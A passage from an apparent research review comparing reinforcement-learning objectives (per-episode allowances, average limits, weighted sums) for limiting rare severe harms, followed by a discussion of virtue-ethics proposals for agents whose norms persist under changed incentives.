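| Allowance of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% |

The agent with the allowance almost never exceeded it, but it killed something in more episodes than the agent with an average limit. If even one kill is serious, the average limit gave the better result of the two. A strict version with no allowance almost eliminated kills. Larger allowances brought no benefit in this test. Raising the allowance from one to four slightly reduced the return and doubled the kills in the worst tenth of episodes.

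The agent has to observe its running totals to learn this behavior, because its best move depends on how much of the allowance is left. Singh and colleagues gave a weighted-sum agent the same information and its worst episodes hardly improved, so the difference came from the objective rather than the added information.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about language models. In *Beyond Expectations*, they argue that training on average reward leaves rare but severe outputs poorly controlled, and they propose a method that lets users ask for improvements at chosen points of the distribution. Neither approach helps with a harm that never occurs in training or testing, such as running over the hand of someone who has fainted.

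### Dispositions instead of rules and single rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley argue for a broader change, to agents whose dispositions persist when incentives, partners or surroundings change. They draw on virtue ethics, which puts character before rules or outcomes. Besides objecting to combining moral considerations in a single reward, they argue that rule-based agents are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change, and that such agents comply without acquiring lasting habits.

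This suggests testing an agent by changing the incentives and measuring how much of its behavior persists. An agent that breaks a norm 1% of the time in training conditions but 20% of the time when violations earn twice the reward would do worse on this test than one that goes from 3% to 4%, even though the first would do better on the usual evaluation. Anchoring would do poorly, because in the earlier example of a norm that people violate 2% of the time, doubling the gain at λ = 1 raises the agent's violation rate from 13% to 53%.

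Their proposals for building such agents are less developed, and they report no experiments. Agents would learn dispositions by observing imperfect but well-meaning examples, and affinity-based reinforcement learning would keep them near a "virtue prior", a reference policy that represents good character. An orchestrator would first block actions that break non-negotiable rules, then choose between a virtue policy and one that aims for the best outcomes, with a safe fallback. The designer could also draw on traditions beyond the usual Western theories, for example by rewarding low-impact, reversible actions, inspired by the Daoist idea of *wu wei*.

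Several of the problems above would remain. The virtue prior, like an imitation policy, needs sensible probabilities for the case of the person who has fainted. The affinity-based penalty barely penalizes a rare but terrible action, because it uses squared differences. The orchestrator has to recognize which kind of situation it is in, and its first component is a set of rules.

Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any of these methods can avoid turning ethical guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that standard reinforcement learning may make this unavoidable. Their later work with Singh does use a single number for each episode, but no amount of game reward can make up for exceeding the allowance. The objection therefore applies more strongly to weighted sums than to single rewards in general.
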